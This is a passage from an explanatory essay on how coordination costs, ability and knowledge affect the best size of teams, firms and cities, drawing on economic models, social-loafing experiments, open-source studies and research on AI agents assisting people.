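Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* takes up a proposal by Harlan Mills to organise programmers like a surgical team. One chief programmer, the surgeon, designs and writes the program, while nine others support the work with tasks such as testing, building tools and keeping records. One of the nine, the copilot, discusses the design with the surgeon, who settles any disagreement. A project of 200 people then has 20 surgeons, who form 190 pairs, compared with 19,900 pairs among all 200 people. Only the surgeons make design decisions,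 which reduces the number of people who must agree but requires finding 20 people able to make those decisions.

Whether dividing a group reduces communication depends on how well the division follows the dependencies in the work. Suppose 100 people make ten products, with ten people on each, and everyone depends on the nine others who work on the same product, so 450 pairs need to coordinate. If the firm has one department per product, both people in every pair are in the same department. If it instead puts all the designers in one department, all the testers in another and so on, with one person from every product in each, every pair has to coordinate across departments.

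When departments are grouped by specialty under a strict chain of command, a question between two people in different departments who work on the same product goes up to a department manager, on to the head, down to another manager and finally to the colleague. If each of these four hand-overs loses 10% of what remains of the message, 66% reaches the colleague. The head also has to pass on all of these questions, but would handle none of them if departments matched products. The firm may still prefer to group specialists together because they absorb one another's information faster, but it has to weigh that gain against the extra messages.

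In practice people bypass the chain of command. In the 1960s Boeing had to develop aircraft faster to keep up with its competitors. Patacconi, citing a study by Galbraith, reports that the company cut the first phase of product development from four years for the 727 to four months for the 747. The shorter schedule made coordination harder and overloaded people with information. Boeing kept its specialist departments but assigned more staff to liaison and to task forces that connected the departments directly. Such links let people communicate without going through the head, but give them more contacts to keep up with.

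Some tasks are hard to split into independent parts, such as the overlapping features that the pairs of AI agents had to write. Van Zandt's shops can be split this way only because what one shop receives does not affect another shop's costs, except by leaving less of the resource to share. If one shop's advertising drew customers away from its neighbour, two divisions could each make the best decision for their own shops and still leave the firm worse off.

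### Instructions or prices

In the table of control loss, the firm with the highest output minus wages has 100,000 workers and earns 6,987 units. Ten firms of 10,000 workers would together earn 20,110, and 100,000 people working alone, without managers or control loss, would earn 100,000. On these figures, everyone should work alone, but the calculation leaves out the cost of buying and selling among so many independent producers.

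In 1937, Ronald Coase explained the existence of firms by the cost of trading in a market. People who trade with one another have to find out prices and negotiate contracts, often a separate one for each exchange. An employee instead signs one contract, agreeing to follow an employer's directions within certain limits. When the work changes, the employer can give new instructions without negotiating again. *The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson 1988) restates Coase's argument that a firm has a role when it can organise transactions at less cost than the market can. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making the same transaction in the market.

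A price can coordinate people who know little about one another. A furniture maker who buys screws needs to know their size, quality and price, but not why the price of steel has risen. Simon observed that the price of a commodity depends strongly on only a few other commodities and on some general averages, which makes much of an economy nearly decomposable. Consumers are an exception, because their spending connects most industries. Prices work less well when buyers cannot say in advance exactly what they will need. An engineer who adjusts a design every day can ask a colleague for each change, but would have to agree on a new price each time with an outside supplier.

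Control loss and delay raise the cost of organising more work inside a firm, which affects where the boundary falls. In the simplified example, splitting the firm of 100,000 workers into ten would save about 13,000 units a year. The split is worthwhile only if trade between the ten new firms would cost less than that.

Williamson traced the theory to what Coase called a tautology, which Coase wryly defined as "a proposition that is clearly right". Like Steiner's identity for process loss, the theory predicts nothing by itself. Someone must first measure the costs of management and trade. Cheaper communication can lower both, because it makes it easier to manage a large firm and to find and deal with outside suppliers. Firms therefore grow only if it lowers the cost of management by more than the cost of trade.

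## How abler members and cheaper coordination change the best size

Easier communication and abler members can each make a group's best size larger or smaller. The direction depends on what the group wants to maximise and on what stays the same when its members improve.

### Total output, profit and deadlines

In the time-budget model, total output is highest at (1 + h)/(2h) members, where h is the share of the week that each member spends on every colleague. This size does not depend on ability, a, because doubling everyone's ability doubles both what a new member produces and the output lost when colleagues spend time on that member. With h = 0.01, the best size for total output stays at about 50 when ability doubles, while output doubles. Halving h to 0.005 also nearly doubles the highest possible output, but raises the best size to about 100.

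Ability does matter to an employer who pays wages. Suppose each unit of output sells for p and each member costs w a week. Profit is p·a·n·(1 − h(n − 1)) − w·n, which is highest at

n = (1 + h − w/(pa))/(2h)

The term w/(pa) is the wage as a share of what a full week of work sells for. If that share is one half and h = 0.01, profit is highest at about 25 members. If ability doubles and the wage stays the same, the share falls to a quarter and the most profitable size rises to 38, because the extra members, who would previously have added less than their wage, now add more. The most profitable size can never exceed the 50 or so members that maximise total output.

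All this assumes that abler people earn no more. If people who are twice as able earn twice as much, the best size for profit stays at about 25. If they earn three times as much, it falls to 13.

A group with a fixed job needs fewer members when they are abler. For example, a job that would keep one person busy for 180 weeks takes 24 people to finish in ten weeks when h = 0.01. If they were twice as able, it would take ten people, fewer than half as many, because people in the smaller group spend 9% of their time communicating instead of 23%. This group could also be smaller if communication took less time, although the same change doubled the best size for total output.

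| Number of members | At the start (h = 0.01) | Ability doubled | h halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best size for total output | about 50 | about 50 | about 100 |
| Best size for profit, with the wage fixed | about 25 | 38 | about 50 |
| Fewest who can meet the deadline | 24 | 10 | 20 |

Abler members can also make others unnecessary when a group needs only one right answer. Suppose members try independently and each attempt costs 5% of what the answer is worth. If each has a 20% chance of finding it, a group of seven maximizes expected value minus cost. With a 50% chance the best size is four, and with a 90% chance it is two. Members with a 4% chance aren't worth employing, so the best size first rises with ability and then falls. In some experiments with AI agents, too, stronger models did best in smaller teams.

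Ability (a) and the cost of a link (h) may be related, since an abler colleague may need less explanation. Stronger language models have been able to agree in larger groups than weaker ones, which resembles a fall in h more than a rise in a.

### When every step must succeed

Reliability affects group size differently than speed does. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, failed in cold weather. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) builds an economic model on this example. In this model, a product requires n tasks, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. A worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's value that remains after the worker does their task.

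Suppose a product with n tasks is worth n if everything goes right, so that more complicated products are more valuable. Its expected value is then n·qⁿ. One more task multiplies the potential value by (n + 1)/n but also multiplies the expected share that survives by q. The extra task is worth adding only while q is greater than n/(n + 1). The peak lies at

n = −1/ln q

When workers are 95% reliable, expected value is highest with 19 or 20 tasks, which tie. When they are 99% reliable, it is highest with 99 or 100, and the peak value rises from 7.2 to 36.6. Cutting the error rate to a fifth thus makes it worthwhile to attempt products with five times as many tasks.

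That calculation treats workers as free. In Kremer's model firms compete for them, so a firm has to choose the number of tasks that gives the highest output per worker. If B(n) is the value per task of a flawless product, the best number satisfies −ln q = B′(n)/B(n). For example, when B(n) is the square root of n, the best number is about 10 tasks at 95% reliability and about 50 at 99%. Output per worker, which equals the wage, more than doubles, from 1.9 to 4.3.

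The higher wage depends on having equally reliable colleagues. Suppose two workers are 90% reliable, two are 60% reliable, and each product needs two workers. Pairing like with like gives an expected 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 good products, while mixed pairs give 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. A firm that already has good workers therefore gains most from another good one and will outbid other firms. Kremer used this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, though he acknowledged that such differences have several possible causes.

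In this model, n is the number of tasks, not workers. Having one worker put on the bolt and another put on the nut creates no new opportunity for error, so it does not raise n. Kremer expected firms with more tasks to have more workers only because people become more efficient when they specialise.

The model also assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If someone could spot every failed step and have it redone once, a step that succeeds 95% of the time would succeed 99.75% of the time. The peak would then move from about 20 steps to about 400, but this would require 5% more attempts, plus the checking. In a variant where workers can discard defective items between stages, Kremer found that the most skilled should work last, where a mistake wastes the most earlier work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the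 canvas and painted most of a figure, and he added the face and hands if their work was acceptable.

### When everyone reads everyone's work

*The Novelty Bottleneck* disputes the assumption made so far that an abler member takes no more of each colleague's time than a less able one.

Suppose every member reads everything the others produce, and reading one unit takes r of a week. A member who produces x units spends x/a of the week producing them and r·x·(n − 1) reading everyone else's. The two together fill the week, so x = a/(1 + r·a(n − 1)), and the group's total output is

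n·a/(1 + r·a(n − 1))

| Total output per week | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, r = 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| a = 2, r = 0.1 | 2 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| a = 10, r = 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| a = 20, r = 0.1 | 20 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| a = 1, r = 0.05 | 1 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 |

As long as producing a unit takes longer than reading one, total output rises with group size towards a ceiling of 1/r. With r = 0.1, the ceiling is ten units a week, the most one person could read in that time. In a group of 100, doubling everyone's ability raises output by 5%, while halving the reading time raises it by 83%.

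If members can produce work faster than they can read it, adding members lowers total output. Total output is then highest with one person, who has nobody else's work to read. This could happen in a team whose members use AI to generate documents faster than they can read each other's. The team could avoid this by reading summaries or by dividing the work so that most people need to read only a few colleagues' output.

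### Knowledge and specialisation

In the time-budget model, output per member is highest when people work alone. But people get better at a job when they do only part of it, a main reason for working together that the model leaves out. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, weighed this gain against coordination costs.

Their workers are identical at the start, and a product requires a large range of tasks, all of them essential. In a team of n, each worker takes 1/n of the tasks. Workers divide their time between learning their tasks and doing them. With fewer tasks to learn, each can learn them better, so output per member grows with team size. The cost of coordinating specialists also grows, through misunderstandings, shirking and members who hold out for a larger share. In the version they worked out in full, net output per member is

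y = K·n^θ − λ·n^β

K combines workers' general knowledge with the available technology, θ measures the gain from specialising, and λ and β set the coordination cost. If β is greater than θ, the cost eventually overtakes the gain, and net output per member is highest at

n = (θK/(βλ))^(1/(β − θ))

When θ = 0.5, β = 1, K = 1 and λ = 0.1, the best size for net output per member is 25. Each member then produces 2.5 units, compared with 0.9 for someone working alone. If K doubles, the best size rises to 100 and each member produces 10. If λ halves instead, the best size also rises to 100, but each member produces only 5. The best size depends on the ratio of K to λ, so a growing team could reflect either more knowledge or easier coordination.

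The fourfold increase depends on the numbers chosen. If coordination cost per member rose with the square of team size (β = 2), doubling K would increase the best team size by only 59%.

Becker and Murphy's assumption that knowledge leaves the cost of coordination unchanged matters more. Coordination takes members' time, and an hour is worth more when the person knows more. If the coordination cost λ rises in proportion to knowledge K, the two effects cancel and the best size does not change, just as ability cancels out of the time-budget model. Their conclusion that knowledge enlarges teams therefore holds only if the gain from specialising grows faster than the value of the time spent coordinating.

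The history of medicine fits their conclusion. At most 15% of doctors in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with more than 75% of American doctors by the time of their paper. Most paediatricians still treat all childhood diseases, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would otherwise have to take the child to several narrow specialists. Some paediatricians do specialise in diseases that take extensive knowledge to treat, such as cancer.

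This is weak support, however. Becker and Murphy assumed that knowledge favours larger teams partly because their model could not otherwise explain why specialisation grew. They also conceded that growing markets could account for many of their examples. Finally, they defined a team as everyone who contributes to a product, even if they work in different firms. The company that makes a car's doors belongs to the car manufacturer's team, so teams can grow while firms shrink.

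### Knowing the answer or asking for it

Workers need less knowledge if they can ask someone who knows more. Garicano's theory of hierarchy, from 2000, is about the choice between learning and asking. Workers learn to solve the common problems and take the rest to a manager, who specialises in solving them. Training workers costs money, and answering each of their questions takes a manager's time.

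Suppose a worker meets 40 problems a week, solves 80% of them and asks a manager about the other eight. If each question takes half an hour of the manager's time, the worker needs four hours of help a week, and a manager with a 40-hour week can supervise ten workers.

The manager can serve more workers when workers can acquire knowledge more easily. If better reference software lets workers solve 90% of their problems on their own, each needs only two hours of help and the manager can serve 20 workers.

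The effect of faster communication is less certain. If answering a question takes 15 minutes instead of 30, a manager could again serve 20 workers who know as much as before. But the firm trained its workers to save managers' time, and each question now takes less of it, so the firm may train workers to solve only 60% of their problems. Each worker would then ask 16 questions a week and again need four hours of help, which would bring the manager's span back to ten.

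*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) tested these predictions on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers telephoned plant managers in 2006 and asked how many people reported to them, how much they could invest without headquarters' permission, and whether workers set their own pace and divided tasks among themselves. A marketing database showed which software each firm used.

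They counted design and manufacturing programs as making knowledge easier for production workers to get, and company-wide databases of orders, stocks and finances as doing the same for plant managers. They counted internal networks that connected a firm's sites as making communication easier. Both kinds of software were associated with more autonomy for the people who used them and with more direct reports for plant managers. The networks were associated with less autonomy for both workers and plant managers, and had no clear effect on the number of direct reports.

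Rival theories do not predict this pattern. Both kinds of technology should have shifted decisions downwards if they mattered mainly by helping units coordinate with one another, or upwards if they mattered mainly by making headquarters better informed.

Firms choose their software, so the choice might reflect how they were already organised. Bloom and colleagues therefore used differences that firms had not chosen, such as their distance from the German town where the leading supplier of the databases started. Firms closer to the town were more likely to have such a database. The results became stronger, but the method works only if distance from the town affects a firm's organisation solely through the databases. The study also measured the group around one manager, not the best size for a whole firm.

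In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard estimated that passing problems upwards raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%. They inferred this from lawyers' earnings, using a model in which people of different skill sort themselves into such hierarchies, so the estimate depends on how accurate the model is.

### AI as a helper

An AI system can take either position in such a hierarchy, solving routine problems or answering workers' questions. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, worked out how firms would employ AI agents alongside people with different amounts of knowledge. In one outcome, the agents are the most knowledgeable workers and take their questions to the most knowledgeable people, but they also answer questions from the least knowledgeable human workers. By Garicano's reasoning, if AI workers ask fewer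 questions than the human workers they replace, an expert could supervise more of them.

*The Turing Valley* (2024) models AI agents that pass the problems they fail on to a person. If such a problem takes the person as long as a new one would, the number of agents one person can support is 1 divided by the agents' failure rate. One person can therefore support five agents that fail 20% of the time, or 20 that fail 5% of the time. Abler agents mean a larger group in this model because computing power is plentiful and human time limits the number of groups.

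Giving a person the problems that the agents fail to solve raises output only if the person can solve a larger share of those than of problems in general. If someone can solve 60% of all problems but 75% of those that defeat the agents, an hour spent on the agents' failures produces more than an hour of working alone. If the person knows nothing the agents don't, that hour adds nothing. Earlier models assumed that a manager knows everything a worker knows and more. Under that assumption, hierarchy raises output only when answering a question takes less time than tackling a new problem.

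Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, measured what a human colleague adds when AI help is available. In a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024, they randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, participants developed a product idea for their own business unit, and experts scored the ideas without knowing who had used AI.

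| Compared with one person without AI | Average quality (standard deviations) | Chance of a top-tenth solution |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A second person added 0.24 standard deviations without AI but only 0.02 with it. One explanation is that AI supplied knowledge the partner would otherwise have brought. Without AI, people working alone in research and development proposed more technical ideas than their commercial colleagues, and with AI this difference disappeared. But the estimates are imprecise, and the gap between pairs with and without AI was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that a partner adds less when people have AI.

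For average quality per person, the best group size with AI was clearly one. A firm that cares mainly about exceptional ideas, as Procter & Gamble did, would have almost the same chance of getting one from a pair as from two people working separately, provided it could recognise the better of two proposals. With AI, 15.0% of pairs reached the top tenth, compared with 7.7% of individuals. If two individuals' results were independent, the chance that at least one reached the top tenth would be 14.8%.

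A human partner may help people choose the best of their ideas. In the experiment reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, participants wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI. The participants were mostly strangers who worked together for a day, so the experiment could not measure how well long-standing teams choose. It also could not measure what a third or fourth person would add.

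AI also gave colleagues more to read. A person working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and about 890 with it, while average quality rose by roughly 10%. On a larger team where everyone had to read every proposal in full, members would spend more than twice as long on each one.

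## What has been measured in human teams

Models of group size contain constants that must be measured, such as the share of time that each colleague takes. The oldest well-known measurements come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who made them in the 1880s and published them in 1913. Kravitz and Martin (1986) explain in *Ringelmann rediscovered* that he mainly wanted to know how workers should push or pull a load, and compared groups with individuals only as a side question. For a long time, psychologists knew his results only from a short 1927 summary in German. In 1979, Latane and colleagues still thought he was a German psychologist who had never published the study.

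### Pulling on a rope

One man pulled with an average force of 63 kg, and eight men together pulled with 248 kg, about half of what they could have produced.

| Men pulling | Total pull (kg) | Share of potential | Missing pull for each pair of men (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 117 | 93% | 9 |
| 3 | 160 | 85% | 10 |
| 8 | 248 | 49% | 9 |

The missing pull grows in proportion to the number of pairs, which Steiner took as a sign of poor coordination. Ringelmann also blamed coordination, though he knew that motivation might play a part. The figures fit the time-budget model with h = 0.07, as if each companion reduced a man's pull by 7% of what he could pull alone. On that curve total pull peaks at eight men, the largest group in the data. It falls to zero by sixteen men, so the pattern cannot hold for much larger groups.

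In *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974), Ingham, Levinger and colleagues repeated the test with 102 male students in 17 groups of six. Ringelmann's men might have slipped, pulled at different angles or wasted strength holding up the rope, so the new apparatus had angled footrests, a crank to keep the rope taut and an electronic gauge. Each group pulled in every size from one to six, in random order. Pairs reached 91% of their potential, threes 82% and sixes 78%. The differences among groups of three to six were not statistically significant.

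This curve differs from Ringelmann's. If each member's pull settles near 80% of what they pull alone, total pull rises in a straight line beyond three people and never peaks. The frame had no room for eight people, so nobody knows whether the students would have dropped to 49% as Ringelmann's men did.

A second experiment tested how much of the loss came from reduced effort. Thirty-six students took turns pulling blindfolded at the front of the rope, with up to five of the experimenters' assistants behind them. The assistants swayed the rope and grunted but did not pull. Students pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed one other person was helping, 85% with two helpers and 86% with five. Reduced effort therefore accounts for 15 of the 18 percentage points lost in real groups of three, and 14 of the 22 lost in groups of six. The comparison is rough because different students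 took part in each experiment.

The design also had a flaw, which Latane and colleagues pointed out. Students who were not pulling stood and watched, so someone pulling alone had an audience of five, while someone who believed that all six were pulling had none. The students may have tried harder alone because they were being watched, rather than eased off because they were in a group.

Latane and colleagues ran a shouting experiment that kept the audience constant. Students shouted at 82% of their solo intensity when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and at 74% when they believed five were. Pairs who actually shouted together produced 66% of the sum of their solo outputs, and groups of six produced 36%. The researchers concluded that reduced effort and poor coordination each caused half the loss. This fits the pairs better than the groups of six, because reduced effort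 explains 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in pairs but only 26 of the 64 lost in groups of six.

"Many Hands Make Light the Work" (1979) measured the sound pressure of people shouting alone and in groups, and attributed part of the groups' shortfall to poor coordination. Much of that part comes from the way sound combines, so it is little evidence about coordination at work. Unsynchronised voices combine like independent noises, so n equally loud people produce √n times the pressure of one person. Groups of two, four and six would therefore reach 71%, 50% and 41% of the sum of their solo outputs even if everyone shouted at full strength. The first experiment, which had no sham groups, measured 71%, 51% and 40%, so it gives no clear evidence of reduced effort. The sham groups do give such evidence, because in them one person shouted alone while believing that others were shouting too.

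In the rope-pulling and shouting experiments, students put in 10% to 26% less effort in groups than alone, and most of the drop appeared with the first one or two companions. The students had little reason to care about the result, and nobody could tell how much each had contributed to the group's total.

### Mapping a disaster

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) tested teams on a job that, unlike pulling a rope, people can discuss and divide among themselves. After a disaster, online volunteers read messages from the area, pick out those that report real damage and mark the damage on a map. In the experiment, workers hired through the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk did this with 1,567 Twitter messages about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012. The experimenters assigned the workers at random to 47 teams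 of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 members. Each team had an hour and organised itself. Members' pay depended on both their own active time and their team's result.

The score, which could not exceed 1, combined the share of a team's reported events that were genuine with the share of 49 known events that the team found. Scores rose with the number of hours a team's members worked, all the way to the largest teams. Many people in those teams complained that there were too many members to coordinate, but scores did not decline as Brooks's law would suggest. The gains seemed to shrink as teams grew, but this curvature was not statistically significant, and a straight line fitted almost as well. There were only four teams at each of the three largest sizes.

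Members of the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, although their pay rewarded activity. They also moved to easier work, spending about half as much time classifying and locating events and about 50% more time sorting messages, often just by clicking to delete irrelevant ones.

To test whether working together made up for this, Mao and colleagues pooled the reports of randomly chosen people who had worked alone. Small teams did worse than pools of the same size. The pools' scores peaked at about eight people and then fell, because each extra person added errors that nobody removed. Teams of 16 or more averaged 0.535, while pools of 16 to 18 averaged 0.348.

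The pools still found more of the genuine events at every size, so the large teams' advantage came from correcting and merging reports. Having 15 people work separately and a sixteenth check their reports might have given much of the same benefit, but the experiment did not test this. The pools were also drawn from just 18 people who worked alone, so the largest pools contained nearly the same members each time.

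### When a group beats its best member

Whether a group is worth forming may depend on how complex its task is. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) had people assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and rules limited the choice, for example by keeping two students out of the same or neighbouring rooms. Adding students, rooms and rules made the task more complex and left everything else the same. *Empirica*, a paper on the software behind the experiment, reports that people first worked alone, which measured their individual skill, and then in groups of three.

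On the most complex versions, but not on simple ones, groups were as fast as their fastest member and more efficient than their most efficient one. The University of Pennsylvania's summary, *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, adds that the groups' solutions got worse as complexity rose, but their gain in speed more than made up for it. Efficiency here is based on elapsed time, not total labour. Three people who finish as fast as the quickest of them use three times the labour, so the result supports forming a group when speed matters and labour is cheap. MIT Sloan reports that Almaatouq advises managers who need a workable answer quickly to give a complex problem to a group and a simple one to people working independently.

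The effect of complexity depends on the task. *The Task Space* describes an experiment in which 1,231 people did a selection of 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity, alone or in groups of three or six. Greater complexity again favoured groups in room assignment, but it favoured individuals in Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions. Across all tasks, groups did better than their average member would have done alone in 93% of the conditions, but better than their best member in only 26%.

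The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could show that an answer was correct. Groups did well at unscrambling words and badly at moral reasoning. This fits Steiner's account of disjunctive tasks, in which one member's right answer is enough only if the others accept it. However, the experimenters did not vary how provable the answers were separately from other features of the tasks, so groups may do better on tasks with provable answers for some other reason.

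Beating the best member is also a low standard when members' outputs can be added together. On a task that asked for ways to categorise foods, groups produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best of the same number of people working alone. The combined lists of those working alone might still have contained more ideas than the group's list, as in brainstorming.

Researchers have also tested whether some groups are better than others at nearly everything. In 2010 Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and sharing out limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and in the first of two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence. It correlated only weakly with the members'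 average or highest intelligence, and more strongly with how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed earlier data and argued that the data did not support a single factor of collective intelligence. Woolley and others replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups that again found the factor. *The Task Space* cites a review of 21 studies that found collective intelligence only in well-structured tasks, which have checkable answers or set options and a reliable procedure for reaching a solution.

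The dispute matters for models of group size because it concerns why groups of the same size perform differently, though neither view predicts whether adding a sixth member would help. If Bates and Gupta are right, the differences come mostly from the members' ability, whereas if Woolley and colleagues are right, they come largely from process loss, which some groups keep low across tasks.

### Open-source software

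Laboratory groups usually work together for about an hour. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, leave records of years of work by up to hundreds of people. Two teams from ETH Zurich analysed such records with similar methods and reached opposite conclusions. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) re-examined the dispute.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that output rose faster than the number of active developers, in groups of five to a few hundred. In a typical project, twice as many developers produced 2.5 times as much. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers. They estimated that total output grows as team size to the power 0.14, so a team twice as large produces only about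 10% more.

Sornette and colleagues measured output by counting commits, the packages of changes that developers add to the shared code. Scholtes and colleagues instead counted the characters that each commit inserted, deleted or replaced. They objected to counting commits because the average size of a commit varies enormously, and because developers in large teams split their work into small commits to avoid clashing with one another. The number of commits can therefore rise without developers writing any more code.

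They also argued, wrongly, that total commits must grow at least in proportion to the number of active developers, because each makes at least one. If a lone developer makes 20 commits a week and 50 developers make two each, the 50 together make only five times as many. Their own data are similar, with about ten times as many commits per developer in projects with a single active developer as in those with more than 50.

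Counting characters is also biased, in favor of small teams. A project's first commits often contain a large program that someone wrote earlier, and they arrive when the team is still small. But this does not explain the whole disagreement, because Scholtes and colleagues still found that a team twice as large produced only about 19% more when they counted commits instead.

The difference in how the two studies define a team matters more. Sornette and colleagues related output in five-day windows to the number of developers active in each window. Scholtes and colleagues measured output over seven days but counted as a member anyone who had committed code in the previous 295 days, because developers who stay away longer rarely return. The same records can therefore support both conclusions, as an invented example shows.

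| | Small project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who committed in the past 295 days | 10 | 100 |
| Developers active this week | 5 | 16 |
| Units of code this week | 5 | 20 |
| Output per active developer | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Output per team member | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Output per person rises with team size if we count only active developers, but falls if we count all recent contributors. The numbers of active developers in the example are realistic, since the estimates of Scholtes and colleagues imply that the number active in a given week grew roughly as the square root of team size. A team ten times as large therefore had only about three times as many active developers.

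The better definition depends on the question. A manager who pays developers whether or not they are busy should count all of them, but someone who wants to know whether developers help or hinder one another while they work should count only those who are working.

The definition does not explain all of the disagreement, though. When Scholtes and colleagues counted commits and only the developers active that week, which is close to the earlier method, output per developer still fell as teams grew. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of projects or how the curves were fitted. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), a reply from the other side, stressed how much projects differ and how hard it is to say who belongs to one, since a small core may write up to 90% of the code while others contribute once. If projects differ greatly, a curve fitted to all of them together can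 slope differently from the curves fitted to each. But Scholtes and colleagues also fitted each project separately, and output per member fell in all but two, which showed no clear trend.

The two results might apply to groups of different sizes. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* reports an analysis by Murić and others of projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Output rose faster than team size, but the effect weakened above ten members. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* likewise cites the open-source evidence as showing such gains only below 30 to 50 people. This would reconcile some of the findings, but not the claim by Sornette and colleagues that the gains continue up to a few hundred developers.

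Evidence from commercial projects, where team membership is easier to determine, supports Scholtes and colleagues. They cite a study of more than 4,000 industrial projects in which doubling the team did not halve the time taken, and a study of 99 European Space Agency projects in which productivity fell as teams grew.

### The size curve and the selection problem

Some of these results can be compared by calculating how much total output changes, on average, each time a group doubles in size.

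| Study | Work and measure | Sizes | Change in total output per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringelmann | Rope, force | 1 to 8 | +58% |
| Ingham and colleagues | Rope, force | 1 to 6 | +82% |
| Gote and colleagues | Code, with equal contacts per developer | 2 to 1,711 | +40% to +56% |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Code, characters | Fewer than 10 to more than 300 | +10% |
| Sornette and colleagues | Code, commits | 5 to a few hundred | +150% |

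Without process loss, doubling a group's size would raise its output by 100%. Every study in the table except that of Sornette and colleagues found a smaller gain, but none found that a larger group produced less in total. The disaster-mapping teams also improved up to the largest size studied. Total output therefore usually keeps rising with group size, while each additional member adds less. Science shows the same pattern. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) found that the impact of papers responding to crises rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of authors. Output may peak at group sizes larger than those studied.

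The measurements do not support any one formula. The losses Ringelmann measured grow with the number of pairs, while those Ingham and colleagues measured hardly grow after the third member. The mapping teams did worse than pools of separate workers when small and better when large. None of the simple formulas predicts this reversal.

The software figures are also harder to interpret than the experiments because nobody assigned the developers to teams of a given size. A useful program attracts users, and some of them become contributors, so a project may have many developers because it produced a lot. In the week before a release, more developers turn up and each of them does more. A count over a few days will then show output rising faster than the number of developers, even if no developer made any other more productive.

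Large teams can also look worse than they are because managers tend to put more people on harder jobs, which take longer at any team size. Counting people who contribute once and leave as members for most of a year can have the same effect. Gote and colleagues and Scholtes and colleagues both counted them this way, but when Scholtes and colleagues repeated their analysis without these people, output per member still fell as teams grew. However, they chose their 58 projects from the 100 that other developers copied most often, and only from those still active, so their sample contains no failures.

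Random assignment removes these biases, because a group's output cannot then affect its size. The largest randomly assembled team in these experiments had 32 members, who had never worked together before and stopped after an hour.

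## Why cities and whole economies can gain from size

Most of the teams measured so far produced less than twice as much when they had twice as many members. Cities seem to do the opposite. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, gathered data on hundreds of cities in the United States, Europe and China and found that many totals follow a power of population:

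Y = Y₀·N^β

In the formula Y = Y₀N^β, N is the number of inhabitants, Y is a total such as all the wages paid in the city, and Y₀ is a constant that differs between countries and years. For wages, patents and other results of people dealing with one another, β was usually between 1.1 and 1.3. At a typical value of 1.15, a city twice as large has 2^1.15, or 2.22, times the total, which is 11% more per head.

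| Total | β | Difference per head in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | +21% |
| New AIDS cases, US | 1.23 | +17% |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | +12% |
| Wages, US | 1.12 | +9% |
| Household water use, China | 1.01 | +1% |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | −15% |

People in larger cities need less road each because they share it. They also suffer more crime and disease, so a high exponent shows that people affect one another more, not that they are better off. These figures compare different cities at about the same date, so they do not imply that a city will become 11% more productive if its population doubles.

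### More contacts, but not with everyone

In *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, Bettencourt (2013) derived a similar exponent from how people meet. The number of people someone meets while moving around a city depends on how crowded its public spaces are. In the theory, public space grows more slowly than population, so people in larger cities have more contacts.

The first step is to find how a city's area, A, grows with its population, N. Even a newcomer must be able to afford to travel across the city. The cost of that trip grows in proportion to the city's width, √A, and a newcomer's income grows in proportion to the city's density, N/A. If cost and income stay in balance, A grows as N^(2/3).

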